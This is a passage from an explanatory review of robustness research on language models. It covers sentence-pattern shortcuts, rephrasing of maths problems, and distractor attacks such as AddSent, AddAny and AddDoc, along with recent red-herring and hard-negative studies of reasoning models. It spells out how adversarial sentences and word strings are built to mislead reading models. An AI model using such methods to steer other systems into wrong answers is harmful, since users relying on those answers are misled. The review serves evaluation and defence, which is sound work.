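| 1B, other area's pattern | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B, own pattern | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B, other area's pattern | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B, own pattern | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
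| 13B, other area's pattern | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Moving a fact into a sentence from another area lowered the score by 41 to 54 points. Antonyms made little difference as long as the pattern stayed the same, so the models' answers depended little on what the sentence claimed. Paraphrasing within the same area hurt the larger models much less than the smaller ones. The largest lost 10 points and the smallest lost 40.

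But the design almost forces this result. The researchers deliberately made the wording neutral, so the sentence pattern was the best clue to whether the blank needed a country, a genre or a composer. If someone is told only that Paris "evidently shares an established relationship with" something, "France" is one of many reasonable completions. A person trained on the same examples would probably make similar mistakes. The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on a sentence pattern when it has few other clues, but not that models do this with ordinary questions, where the wording usually makes clear what is being asked.

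The random-word results also fit the explanation badly. Those sentences kept the sequence of parts of speech, but the models completed at most 24% of them correctly in the right area. The models must also have relied on some of the actual words, which the antonym sentences mostly kept.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models they had not trained. They used two tasks from a collection of instruction data with fixed prompt templates: judging the sentiment of tweets and judging whether one sentence follows from another. On tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with synonyms in familiar templates and 0.48 in unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36.

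In this second test, Shaib and colleagues did not know which templates a model associated with which inputs, so they called a template familiar if the model had answered correctly with it and unfamiliar if it had answered wrongly. They then changed a few words and tested the model again. Some gap between the two groups is inevitable with this method, because a model that has failed on one wording will often fail on a near copy, whatever the reason for the first failure. They also say they cannot confirm that GPT-4o was trained on this data, and they tested no reasoning models.

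### Recovering answers with simpler phrasing

If unfamiliar grammar causes errors, simpler and more familiar grammar should remove some of them. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this in *Syntactic Blind Spots* on four sets of maths word problems. For each problem that a model had answered wrongly, their program searched for a correctly answered problem with a similar grammatical structure. Llama-3 8B then rewrote the failed problem in the style of the solved one, and the original model answered the rewritten version. The table shows the results on GSM8K, with the last column calculated from the other two.

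| Model | Accuracy at first | Points recovered | Share of wrong answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-7B | 24.0% | 11.7 | 15% |
| Gemma-7B | 37.8% | 8.3 | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 11.4 | 22% |
| Llama-8B | 75.4% | 7.8 | 32% |
| Qwen-7B | 84.5% | 4.3 | 28% |

Williamson and colleagues report that weaker models gained most. Granite and Mistral did gain the most points, but the two strongest models corrected the largest share of their errors. This makes sense if a strong model's remaining mistakes are more often due to wording and a weak model's to arithmetic.

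These gains overstate what rewording would do in practice, because the researchers reworded only the problems that a model had got wrong. Accuracy could not fall, even if the same rewording would have turned some right answers into wrong ones. The researchers also did not test rewording the failed problems without simplifying them, so it is unclear how many answers any new wording would have corrected. Qwen3-8B's results on SimpleQuestions suggest that the number could be considerable, since the model still answered many paraphrased questions correctly when the paraphrases were meant to be confusing.

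The rewriting also changed more than grammar. One original problem describes at length how Rachel's parents took her to the circus on her birthday and asked about prices at the ticket booth. The new version gets to the seven tickets at $44 each within two sentences. In another problem, five friends are coming to Will's party, and the question is how many cupcakes he needs for "each person" there to have eight. The answer is 48 if Will is included and 40 if he isn't. The new version has him "give each person 8 cupcakes", which more strongly suggests counting only the five guests. A person checked only ten pairs, all of them cases where the rewording had worked.

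As further evidence, the study reports that wrongly answered problems had more complex grammar. Its measure comes from a theory of how people process sentences and has three parts for a question $q$ of $|q|$ words:

$$\text{complexity}(q) = \frac{\sum \text{integration}}{\sum \text{discourse}} + \frac{\max \text{storage}}{|q|} + \sum \text{discourse}.$$

Integration counts the content words between a word and the word it depends on. Storage counts the grammatical expectations still open at a given point, such as a subject whose verb has not yet appeared. Discourse counts the nouns, names, numbers and verbs. On GSM8K, the problems Llama solved had an average score of 23.5, while those it missed averaged 28.1. The other four models showed the same pattern.

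The last term of the measure grows with every content word, although Williamson and colleagues describe the measure as independent of length. In "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", the first term is 0.2 and the last is 5. The score is therefore mostly a count of content words. GSM8K problems with more content words usually also require more calculation steps, so the difference in score between solved and unsolved problems may have little to do with grammar.

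Comparing paraphrases of the same question avoids this confusion, because the facts needed for the answer stay the same. *Hallucination-R1* includes such a comparison for Qwen2.5-3B on SimpleQuestions. The paraphrases that made the model's answer wrong were on average slightly longer and more deeply nested than the others, but the two groups overlapped almost entirely. Complex grammar was evidently not the main reason for those failures, although questions about a single fact offer less opportunity for complicated sentences than the stories in GSM8K.

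## Why does one added sentence mislead a reading model?

A distractor is an added sentence that a careful reader would ignore. Unlike typos, synonyms and paraphrases, it doesn't change the text the model needs to answer the question. Yet when Jia and Liang added distractors in 2017, the scores of sixteen published reading models fell by about half.

### The four steps of AddSent

Jia and Liang added text instead of rewording it because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so a program that has to preserve meaning will often fail. Their main program, AddSent, turns the question into a statement that is deliberately about something else and puts it at the end of the passage. Their example question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

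1. The program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with the nearest word in a table of word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. There are 26 types, such as persons and dates, each with one fixed fake answer. The real answer here is a proper noun, so the fake answer is "Central Park".
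3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence independently, which gives up to five versions. Three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the real answer.

The finished distractor is about a different broadcaster, but it shares the words "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution" with the question and contains a proper noun, the type of answer the question requires.

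AddSent then tries every approved version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If $S_i$ is the set of approved sentences for question $q_i$ with passage $p_i$ and answer $a_i$, and $f$ is the model, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{s\in S_i}\mathrm{F1}\big(f(p_i+s,\,q_i),\,a_i\big).$$

A question with no approved sentence keeps its original passage, so the average includes some questions that have no distractor at all.

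### Three variants

AddOneSent adds one approved sentence at random. It needs no access to the model, so every model gets the same distractors.

AddAny gives up grammar and adds ten words in any order. It starts with random common words and goes through the ten positions several times. At each position it tries 20 more common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that most lowers the model's expected F1,

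$$\sum_{a} P(a\mid p+s,\,q)\;\mathrm{F1}(a,\,a^*),$$

where $a^*$ is the real answer and the sum runs over all the answers the model could give. The program uses this average because a single new word rarely changes the model's top answer, but it often shifts some probability towards a wrong one. The search stops when the top answer has no word in common with the real one. For a ten-word question it can take more than 5,000 queries to the model.

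AddCommon is the same search with common words only, without the extra candidates from the question.

The table shows F1 on 1,000 SQuAD questions for the two models that Jia and Liang used to develop their programs. An ensemble combines several trained copies of a model.

| Test | Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
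| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

Under AddAny, the four models averaged an F1 of 6.7. Jia and Liang also ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve more models that they had not used during development. Across all sixteen models, mean F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent, and the mean under AddOneSent works out to 46.6. One random distractor therefore causes about 29 of the 39 lost points, and searching for the worst version adds only 10. In the synonym attacks on BERT, by contrast, the search caused most of the loss.

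A high score on the original questions did little to protect a model from the added sentence. An ensemble called SEDT fell from 80.1 to 35.0, while the Dynamic Chunk Reader fell from 69.3 to 37.8. The two versions of the Mnemonic Reader scored highest, at 46 to 47. Jia and Liang suggest that this model gathers evidence for the real answer from distant parts of the passage, but they did not test this.

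### Did the sentences mislead people too?

Jia and Liang gave each question to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. People's F1 was 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 under AddOneSent and 79.5 under AddSent.

The drop of 13.1 points under AddSent looks serious, but it comes mostly from the way the test counts errors. AddSent takes the worst result over up to five versions of a passage, and a different group of people answered each version. People make occasional mistakes on any text, so with several groups it becomes likely that at least one of them will slip. Suppose that a group answers correctly with a probability of 0.926 and that errors are independent. The chance that three groups all answer correctly is then

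$$0.926^3 \approx 0.79,$$

which is about the AddSent figure, even if the added sentences confuse nobody. Real errors aren't independent, since some questions are hard for everyone, and the number of versions varied. But the calculation shows how easily the drop could arise by chance. The models have no such excuse, because they give the same answer whenever they receive the same text.

AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because a single group answers a single version of the passage. That group should make about as many chance mistakes as the group that saw the original, so these cancel out in the difference, leaving a loss of 3.4 points. The wrong answers support this interpretation. When people answered the original correctly but failed under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the models.

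### Matching words without checking the claim

Jia and Liang argue that their distractors expose overstability, whereas the faint noise that misleads image-recognition models exposes oversensitivity. Take the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" The sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" does not answer it, because the person and the year are wrong. A model that replies "Chicago" has treated this sentence as equivalent to one about Tesla in 1880.

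A model would make that mistake if it looked for the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question, then picked a phrase there of the right type, such as a city after "What city". Neither step checks whether the sentence is about the right person, company or year. In another of the paper's examples, the question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" The BiDAF ensemble correctly answered "John Elway". After the program added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered "Jeff Dean".

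If the added sentences had answered the questions, the models would have been right to use them. Jia and Liang read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures, where such sentences would be most common, and found only one, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". The added sentence had a different name from the question in 75 of the 100 cases, an antonym in 33, and a different number or date in 17 (some had more than one of these changes). When asked how Kenya curbs corruption, the ensemble answered "corruption", taken from the added sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption".

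Models such as BiDAF and BERT score the start and end of an answer separately, and sometimes they place only one of them in the added sentence. In 5% of the single BiDAF model's failures, the predicted answer was longer than any reference answer in the SQuAD development set, apparently because it began in the original text and ended in the added sentence.

### Which questions survived

If the models match words, they should still answer correctly when the real answer sentence matches the question more closely than the distractor does. Jia and Liang compared the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly under AddSent with those it now got wrong.

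| | Still right | Now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four words in a row from the question also occur in the original passage | 41.5% | 21.0% |
| The question has eight words or fewer | 32.7% | 11.8% |

The result for four-word sequences fits the explanation well. The evidence is stronger because the questions the model still answered correctly tended to be shorter, and shorter questions contain fewer sequences that could match.

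Jia and Liang explain the effect of question length in the same way. AddSent has to change at least one word of the question. A long question still shares its other words with the distractor, but in a short one the change may remove most of the overlap, so that the distractor no longer looks relevant. This is plausible, but some of the questions that models still answered correctly may never have had a distractor, because AddSent returns the original passage when it finds no word to change. This probably happens more often with short questions.

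### What the strings of random words exploit

Word matching doesn't fully explain why an added sentence misleads these models. AddCommon took none of its candidate words from the question, yet it lowered the four models' average F1 to 46.1, nearly as far as AddOneSent did.

Jia and Liang took the text that a search had chosen to mislead each of the four models and tried it on the other three, to see whether the models share the same weaknesses. The table gives averages calculated from their results.

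| Added text | F1 of the model it was chosen against | F1 of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.1 |
| AddAny | 6.7 | 51.0 |

AddSent's sentences lowered the other models' scores nearly as much as the targeted model's. They also did more damage than random approved sentences, which left an average score of 43.4. AddAny's strings lost most of their effect on the other models, probably because its long search finds peculiarities of one trained network, while AddSent exploits the word matching that all these models rely on. AddAny's strings still lowered the other models' scores by over 20 points, possibly in part because they contain question words.

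### Why training permits the shortcut

Every question in the version of SQuAD used here has its answer in the passage, so a model can pick the best candidate without checking whether it answers the question. For most training questions, the candidate that best matches the question's wording and the expected type of answer is probably correct.

The training objective may also limit what a model learns. Yeh and Chen (2019), in *QAInfomax*, draw on Mike Lewis and Angela Fan's argument that a model stops learning from the usual objective once a shortcut works. For the start of the answer, training minimises $-\log P_i$, where $P_i$ is the probability of the correct starting token. The formula for $P_i$ given earlier for BERT implies that the gradient raising that token's score is proportional to $1-P_i$. When word matching already gives $P_i = 0.99$, the gradient is a fiftieth of what it is at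 $P_i = 0.5$, so the model learns little more from that question.

Lewis and Fan built a model with a different objective to avoid this. It scored 83.7 on the original questions and 47.3 under AddSent. QANet, an ordinary model, scored 83.8 and 45.2. The two-point gain under AddSent suggests that the objective is at most a small part of the problem.

### BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa

The models of 2017 learned almost entirely from SQuAD. BERT and its successors are first *pretrained* on a lot of general text, which might be expected to teach them that NBC is not ABC. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) ran the distractor tests on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a related model that learns to predict the words of a text in varying orders. The scores are exact match.

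| Model | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM | 60.8 | 30.0 | 24.8 |
| BERT | 82.5 | 64.6 | 55.9 |
| XLNet | 85.2 | 67.7 | 61.6 |
| RoBERTa | 85.8 | 70.3 | 61.5 |

Under AddSent, Match-LSTM lost 36 points and the pretrained models lost 24 to 27, so pretraining reduced the loss by a quarter to a third. Under AddOneSent, it reduced the loss by 42 to 50%. The improvement is larger relative to the models' original scores. Match-LSTM lost 59% of its score under AddSent, while the pretrained models lost about 30%.

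The pretrained models still make the same kind of mistake. One question asked which company took over Edison Machine Works. The passage named General Electric, and the distractor was "Stark Industries took over Calpine Device Well." All three models chose "Stark Industries". RoBERTa, the best of them on ordinary questions, gave this answer a probability of 99.9%, compared with 75.5% for BERT and 43.3% for XLNet. This is only one example, but little connects the distractor to the question except the words "took over" and the name of a company.

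The AddAny and AddCommon strings that the search found against Match-LSTM and BiDAF transfer poorly to newer models. When Aspillaga and colleagues reused them, BERT's exact match stayed between 69 and 74% with AddAny's strings and between 80 and 82% with AddCommon's, and RoBERTa and XLNet did better still in nearly every case. The researchers didn't repeat the search against the newer models, so their results don't show how BERT would do against strings made for it.

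### How much of the gap did pretraining close?

Other studies report F1 for the same tests, so their models can be compared with the sixteen older ones. Yeh and Chen tested BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT. Yang, Cui and colleagues tested BERT-large in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) and also list KAR, a reader without BERT that looks up relations between words in WordNet. The figures for RoBERTa-large come from *InfoBERT* (2020). In the last two columns, the gap is the loss from the original score, and the percentage is how much smaller that loss is than the average loss of the sixteen models.

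| Model | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent | Gap closed, AddSent | Gap closed, AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen older models | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 | – | – |
| FusionNet ensemble | 83.6 | 51.4 | 60.7 | 17% | 20% |
| KAR | 83.5 | 60.1 | 72.3 | 40% | 61% |
| BERT-base | 88.5 | 51.0 | 63.4 | 4% | 13% |
| BERT-large | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 | 22% | 30% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 | 47% | 55% |

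BERT-base scored much higher than older models on the original questions but lost nearly as many points as they did when a distractor was added. The FusionNet ensemble, which came before BERT, scored slightly higher than BERT-base under AddSent. So pretraining alone was not enough to make a model resist distractors, at least at that size.

KAR started almost 8 points below BERT-large but lost fewer points. It may have a particular advantage here because it uses WordNet, which is also where AddSent gets its antonyms. Either way, its result shows that a model could become more robust without BERT's kind of pretraining.

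The figures for RoBERTa-large need some caution. The formula in *InfoBERT* averages over the set of adversarial examples and has no step for taking the worst sentence for each question. If the researchers scored AddSent this way, their test was milder than the original. They report an exact match score of 66.6 under AddSent, 5 points higher than Aspillaga and colleagues found for the same model. Differences between training runs could also contribute to the gap. For example, *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) reports an F1 of 54.0 for BERT-base under AddSent, 3 points above the figure in the table.

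Pretraining closed almost none of the gap for BERT-base and about half of it for RoBERTa-large. The remaining loss was still much larger than the human loss. On ordinary questions, RoBERTa scored 93.5, slightly above the 92.6 that people scored in Jia and Liang's experiment. With one random distractor, RoBERTa scored 80.6 and people scored 89.2.

Researchers still use AddSent to test models of this kind. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), a baseline version of ELECTRA, another successor of BERT, drops from a score of 85.5 to 68.9 on this test. Training on distractors can raise scores, but the model may just learn to ignore the last sentence of the passage.

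### Distractors for questions that need two documents

Researchers call a question *multi-hop* if answering it requires combining facts from different texts. HotpotQA contains 113,000 such questions, each with ten Wikipedia excerpts. Two of the excerpts contain the necessary facts, and a program chose the other eight for their similarity to the question.

One question asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted in 1992 by IFFHS, a football statistics organisation. A model should first find that his father is Peter Schmeichel, and then that IFFHS voted Peter World's Best Goalkeeper. But only one of the ten excerpts mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can answer by matching those words without identifying the father.

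Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, looked at 50 questions that link two documents through a person or thing, as Peter Schmeichel does here. They found a shortcut of this kind in 26. They then wrote a program, AddDoc, that blocks it by adding false documents:

1. It copies the document that contains the answer and replaces the answer with something similar, so that "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender".
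2. It replaces the title of the copy, and any mention of the other necessary document's title, with random titles. This breaks the link to the person or thing in the question.
3. It adds a genuine document that contains the random title, because a model might otherwise learn that a title mentioned nowhere else marks a fake.

Each added document replaces an irrelevant one, so the total stays at ten. One question was about the headquarters of a company where the singer Sachin Warrier had worked as a software engineer, Tata Consultancy Services in Mumbai. AddDoc changed the company's description to one of "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", an information technology company in Delhi, and the model answered "Delhi".

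Jiang and Bansal tested a model that was strong at the time and their own new model, which reads the question in two steps. They also trained each model to mark the sentences that support its answer. The table shows exact-match scores with four false documents for each document containing the answer.

| Model | Original | With false documents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 15.65 |
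| Baseline, marking evidence | 43.12 | 34.00 | 9.12 |
| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 | 12.97 |
| Two-step, marking evidence | 46.41 | 32.30 | 14.11 |

The average understates the effect on the questions that AddDoc could alter. About 21% of HotpotQA's questions compare two things, such as the ages of two people, and Jiang and Bansal left those unchanged because such questions rarely have a shortcut. The baseline must therefore have lost about 20 points on the remaining questions.

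As with AddSent, the wrong answers nearly always came from the added text. In 96.3% of the baseline's failures, the answer included words from a false document. In a sample of 50 questions, none of the false documents contradicted the real answer.

Jiang and Bansal conclude that the baseline was using shortcuts instead of combining facts. The baseline improved when it was trained to mark its evidence, which supports their conclusion, since matching words around the answer doesn't find the sentence about the father. But the same training did not help the two-step model, whose loss grew slightly. The false documents are also near copies of the real one, so a model that did look for the link between the documents could still confuse the false ones with the real one. The results therefore show that this link had too little influence on the answer, not that the model ignored it.

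A model that still answers correctly after false documents are added has not necessarily combined facts. One question is about who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. The director's name, the fact that it was her debut and the producers' names are all in a single document about *The Babadook*, so adding false documents cannot force the model to use a second source.

DFGN, another multi-hop model, also lost accuracy on Jiang and Bansal's data in *Ask to Understand* (2022). In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), four plausible but false paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 by 14 points.

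## Does irrelevant text still mislead large models that reason before answering?

In two large studies from 2026, irrelevant text lowered the average score of every *reasoning model* tested. Many newer language models are of this kind. Unlike BERT and the other reading models of its time, which mark an answer without writing out any reasoning, they write out long reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. This gives them a chance to identify sentences that have nothing to do with the question.

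### From arithmetic to economics

The earlier tests used school arithmetic problems. For GSM-IC (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to each problem. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, includes a "no-op" variant, which adds a clause that seems relevant but requires no calculation.

In a made-up problem, Nora buys 12 eggs and uses 3, and the question is how many she has left. An irrelevant sentence might be "Her brother is 14 years old", whereas a no-op clause might be "four of the remaining eggs are brown". The answer is 9 in both cases, but a model that treats every number as relevant may subtract the brown eggs and answer 5. Akimitsu (2026) recounts in *Wrong and More Confident* that accuracy fell sharply in the 2023 test and by up to 65% in the 2024 one. Both results come from models that are now old.

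Akimitsu wrote a much harder test of 60 problems in graduate-level microeconomics, each with one verified answer, such as a number or a formula. A typical problem is 226 words long. Each problem also has a second version with a "red herring", an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. Akimitsu gave both versions with and without the request "Provide a complete explanation." The 38 models answered all four variants five times, which gave 45,402 usable answers. Another language model marked these against the verified answers, and a second marker agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

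The models answered 58.7% of the clean problems correctly and about 46% of those with a red herring, a loss of 12.3 points (standard error 2.7). Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points.

### Does reasoning protect a model?

Akimitsu grouped the models by their default behavior. Seventeen reason in a separate, hidden stream of tokens before answering. Sixteen can do this but did not under the study's default settings, and five have no such mode. The last column of the table shows the loss divided by the accuracy on clean problems.

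| Hidden reasoning | Models | Clean | With red herring | Loss in points | Loss as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Available but off | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| None | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

The last column suggests that reasoning gives some protection. For every 100 problems they solved in the clean version, models with hidden reasoning lost a net 17 to the red herring, and models without hidden reasoning lost 31. The study concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the losses in points are similar and the differences between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). But as with typos and synonyms, measuring the loss in points makes the weaker models look more robust than they are.

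This doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference, since the groups also differ in age, maker and general ability. The labels also don't cleanly separate models that reason from those that don't. Even when the prompt had not asked for an explanation, 58% of responses contained one, so many models without hidden reasoning were reasoning in their visible answers. Running the same model with its reasoning turned on and off would be a better test, but Akimitsu used only the default settings.

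Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the red herring's effect. The red herring lowered accuracy by 11.6 points without the request and 13.0 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When an explanation was requested, the red herring also lowered the share of answers whose reasoning matched the reference solution from 57.9% to 45.9%, nearly as large a drop as in accuracy. But the final answer followed from the written reasoning about as often with the red herring (84.6%) as without it (85.9%). A user who only checks whether the reasoning is complete and leads to the stated answer would therefore miss most of these errors.

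### What kinds of text do harm?

A red herring written for one problem is a special case. Models that search the web or hold long conversations also receive text that nobody chose for the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models with three kinds of distractor:

- **Random documents** came from a collection unrelated to the question.
- **Random chats** were conversations that other people had had with a chatbot.
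- **Hard negatives** resemble the question's subject but do not help to answer it. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote them for the reasoning tests, and the retrieval tests, which supply documents to answer from, already contained some.

The study covers 11 tests, including several of tool use and of a model's attitudes. The table averages the study's results for only the six tests of question answering and reasoning: three on retrieval, one on competition mathematics, one on graduate-level science and one on logic puzzles.

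| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79.9 | 75.1 | 74.4 | 53.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.4 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.2 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.6 | 59.7 | 64.4 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 63.6 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 59.3 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42.9 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 19.8 |

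Random text lowered the models' scores by 5 to 14 points, and hard negatives lowered them by 13 to 27. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which scored highest on clean questions, lost the least with random text but was among the models that lost the most with hard negatives. Nearly all of its loss from hard negatives came from three of the six tests. For example, its score fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on the competition problems.

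For these scores, Lee and colleagues let a model answer several times and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ answers was right. They used $k = 8$ when the original test did not specify a number. A model with a 25% chance of being right on each try would succeed at least once in eight tries about 90% of the time, since $1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$. A drop in this score therefore means that right answers became very rare.

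The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, owes much to its way of averaging. It uses the harmonic mean of the 11 scores $x_i$,

$$H = \frac{11}{\sum_{i=1}^{11} 1/x_i},$$

which a single very low score can pull down almost by itself. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hard negatives lowered $H$ from 32.4 to 6.3, mainly because one tool-use score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary mean of the same 11 scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%.

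In the table of results, hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5, while random documents lowered it only to 90.0. The text instead gives 60.5 as the score with random distractors.

### Do distractors make models reason longer?

Lee and colleagues used a sentence encoder to measure how similar each distractor was to its question, then sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the amount of text to read does not explain the longer reasoning. The researchers suggest that models reason at length about a similar distractor because they treat it as useful information.

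They also conclude that reasoning more in the presence of distractors often makes the answers worse. Their comparison cannot establish this, because difficult questions tend to produce both long reasoning and wrong answers, and the five groups contain different pairs of question and distractor. The groups also mix the three kinds of distractor. Hard negatives are bound to be more common among the most similar pairs, so the trend may partly reflect the finding that hard negatives do more harm than random text.

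Akimitsu's design avoids this difficulty by comparing each problem with and without the added passage. The 17 models with hidden reasoning lost accuracy when the passage was added, but their number of reasoning tokens changed by about −1%, with a standard error of 5%. Longer reasoning is evidently not necessary for the harm. Both results may be right for their own kind of distractor, since a 37-word passage is much less to examine than a whole document.

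Lee and colleagues also looked at attention, using simple arithmetic problems about someone who has a cat and a dog, with added text giving a probability that the animals have certain weights. Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave the added words much more attention when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the idea that the distractor misled it, but a model might also attend to a sentence to rule it out.

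### Are the wrong answers more confident?

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu had each model rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 in a separate call, without solving it. The versions with a red herring were rated 0.18 points easier on average, with a standard error of 0.10 (p = 0.071), a tiny difference that does not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Akimitsu did not ask the models how sure they were of their answers, and a model can find a problem easy and still be unsure of its answer. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the models did not see the red herring as an obstacle, but very weak evidence for the title's claim that it made them more confident.

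Lee and colleagues measured uncertainty more directly, from the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. If the candidates for the next token have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy

$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

is near zero when one candidate has nearly all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. They gave the models between zero and ten hard negatives and took the tokens with the highest entropy in each answer. Entropy rose steadily with the number of hard negatives, so the models became less certain. That points in the opposite direction from the economics title, although difficulty ratings and token probabilities are different things and the two studies used different distractors.

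Another result from the difficulty ratings has better support. The red herring did the most damage on the problems that a model had rated as easy in their clean version:

| Rating of the clean problem | Clean | With red herring | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 |

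This pattern arises partly because accuracy cannot fall on a problem that a model never solves. In the hardest quarter, 42% of model-problem pairs had no right answer in ten attempts at the clean problem, compared with 14% in the easiest. The pattern remains after dividing each loss by the clean score, with relative losses of 26% in the easiest quarter and 16% in the hardest. However, when Akimitsu kept only the problems that a model had solved at least half the time, the effect of the rating halved and was no longer statistically significant.

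### How much misleading text does it take?

The economics problems each contained one irrelevant passage, but a system that gathers documents for a question may give the model hundreds. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) studied how accuracy changes as misleading passages make up more of a fixed-length text. None of their four models has a reasoning mode, so the results do not show whether reasoning helps against distracting text.

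Each input contained one passage with the answer and enough other passages to fill between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The "hard" passages came from a keyword search of Wikipedia for the question, and a language model removed those that contained the answer. The rest was either repeated filler text about green grass and blue sky or random Wikipedia passages. The researchers raised the share of hard passages in steps from 0 to 100%, always shuffled the passages, and tested 200 questions at each step. The total length stayed the same, so longer input could not explain a loss of accuracy.

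They summarise the shape of the decline with a drop ratio. If $A(p)$ is the accuracy when a share $p$ of the distractors is hard, then

$$\text{drop ratio} = \frac{A(0\%) - A(10\%)}{A(0\%) - A(100\%)}.$$

If every hard passage did equal harm, the ratio would be 0.1. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, with 128,000 tokens of text and filler as the easy part. The ratios are calculated from the study's detailed results. (Its text gives 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B, but in the results that is the ratio for Llama-3.1-8B.)

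| Model | 0% hard | 1% hard | 10% hard | 100% hard | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 0.50 |

Half or more of the total loss came with the first 10% of hard passages. The image of a first drop of ink is a little misleading because 10% of such a long text is about a hundred passages of 100 to 150 tokens each. At 1%, or roughly ten passages, only the smallest model had lost more than a few points. In a text of 4,000 tokens, where 10% is about three passages, Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing at first (89.0 and 89.5) and only 6.5 points in all.

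The ratio also becomes meaningless when the total loss is small. On HotpotQA, with 128,000 tokens and random passages as the easy part, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.0 with no hard passages, 43.5 with 10% and 48.0 with 100%. The resulting drop ratio of 5.5 reflects little more than chance variation among 200 questions.

Gao and colleagues explain the early loss by the way attention works. Every passage competes for attention with the one that holds the answer. Let $a$ stand for the pull of the distractors on the model's attention if all of them were easy, and $b$ for their pull if all were hard. In a long text, the attention that goes to the right passage is then roughly proportional to

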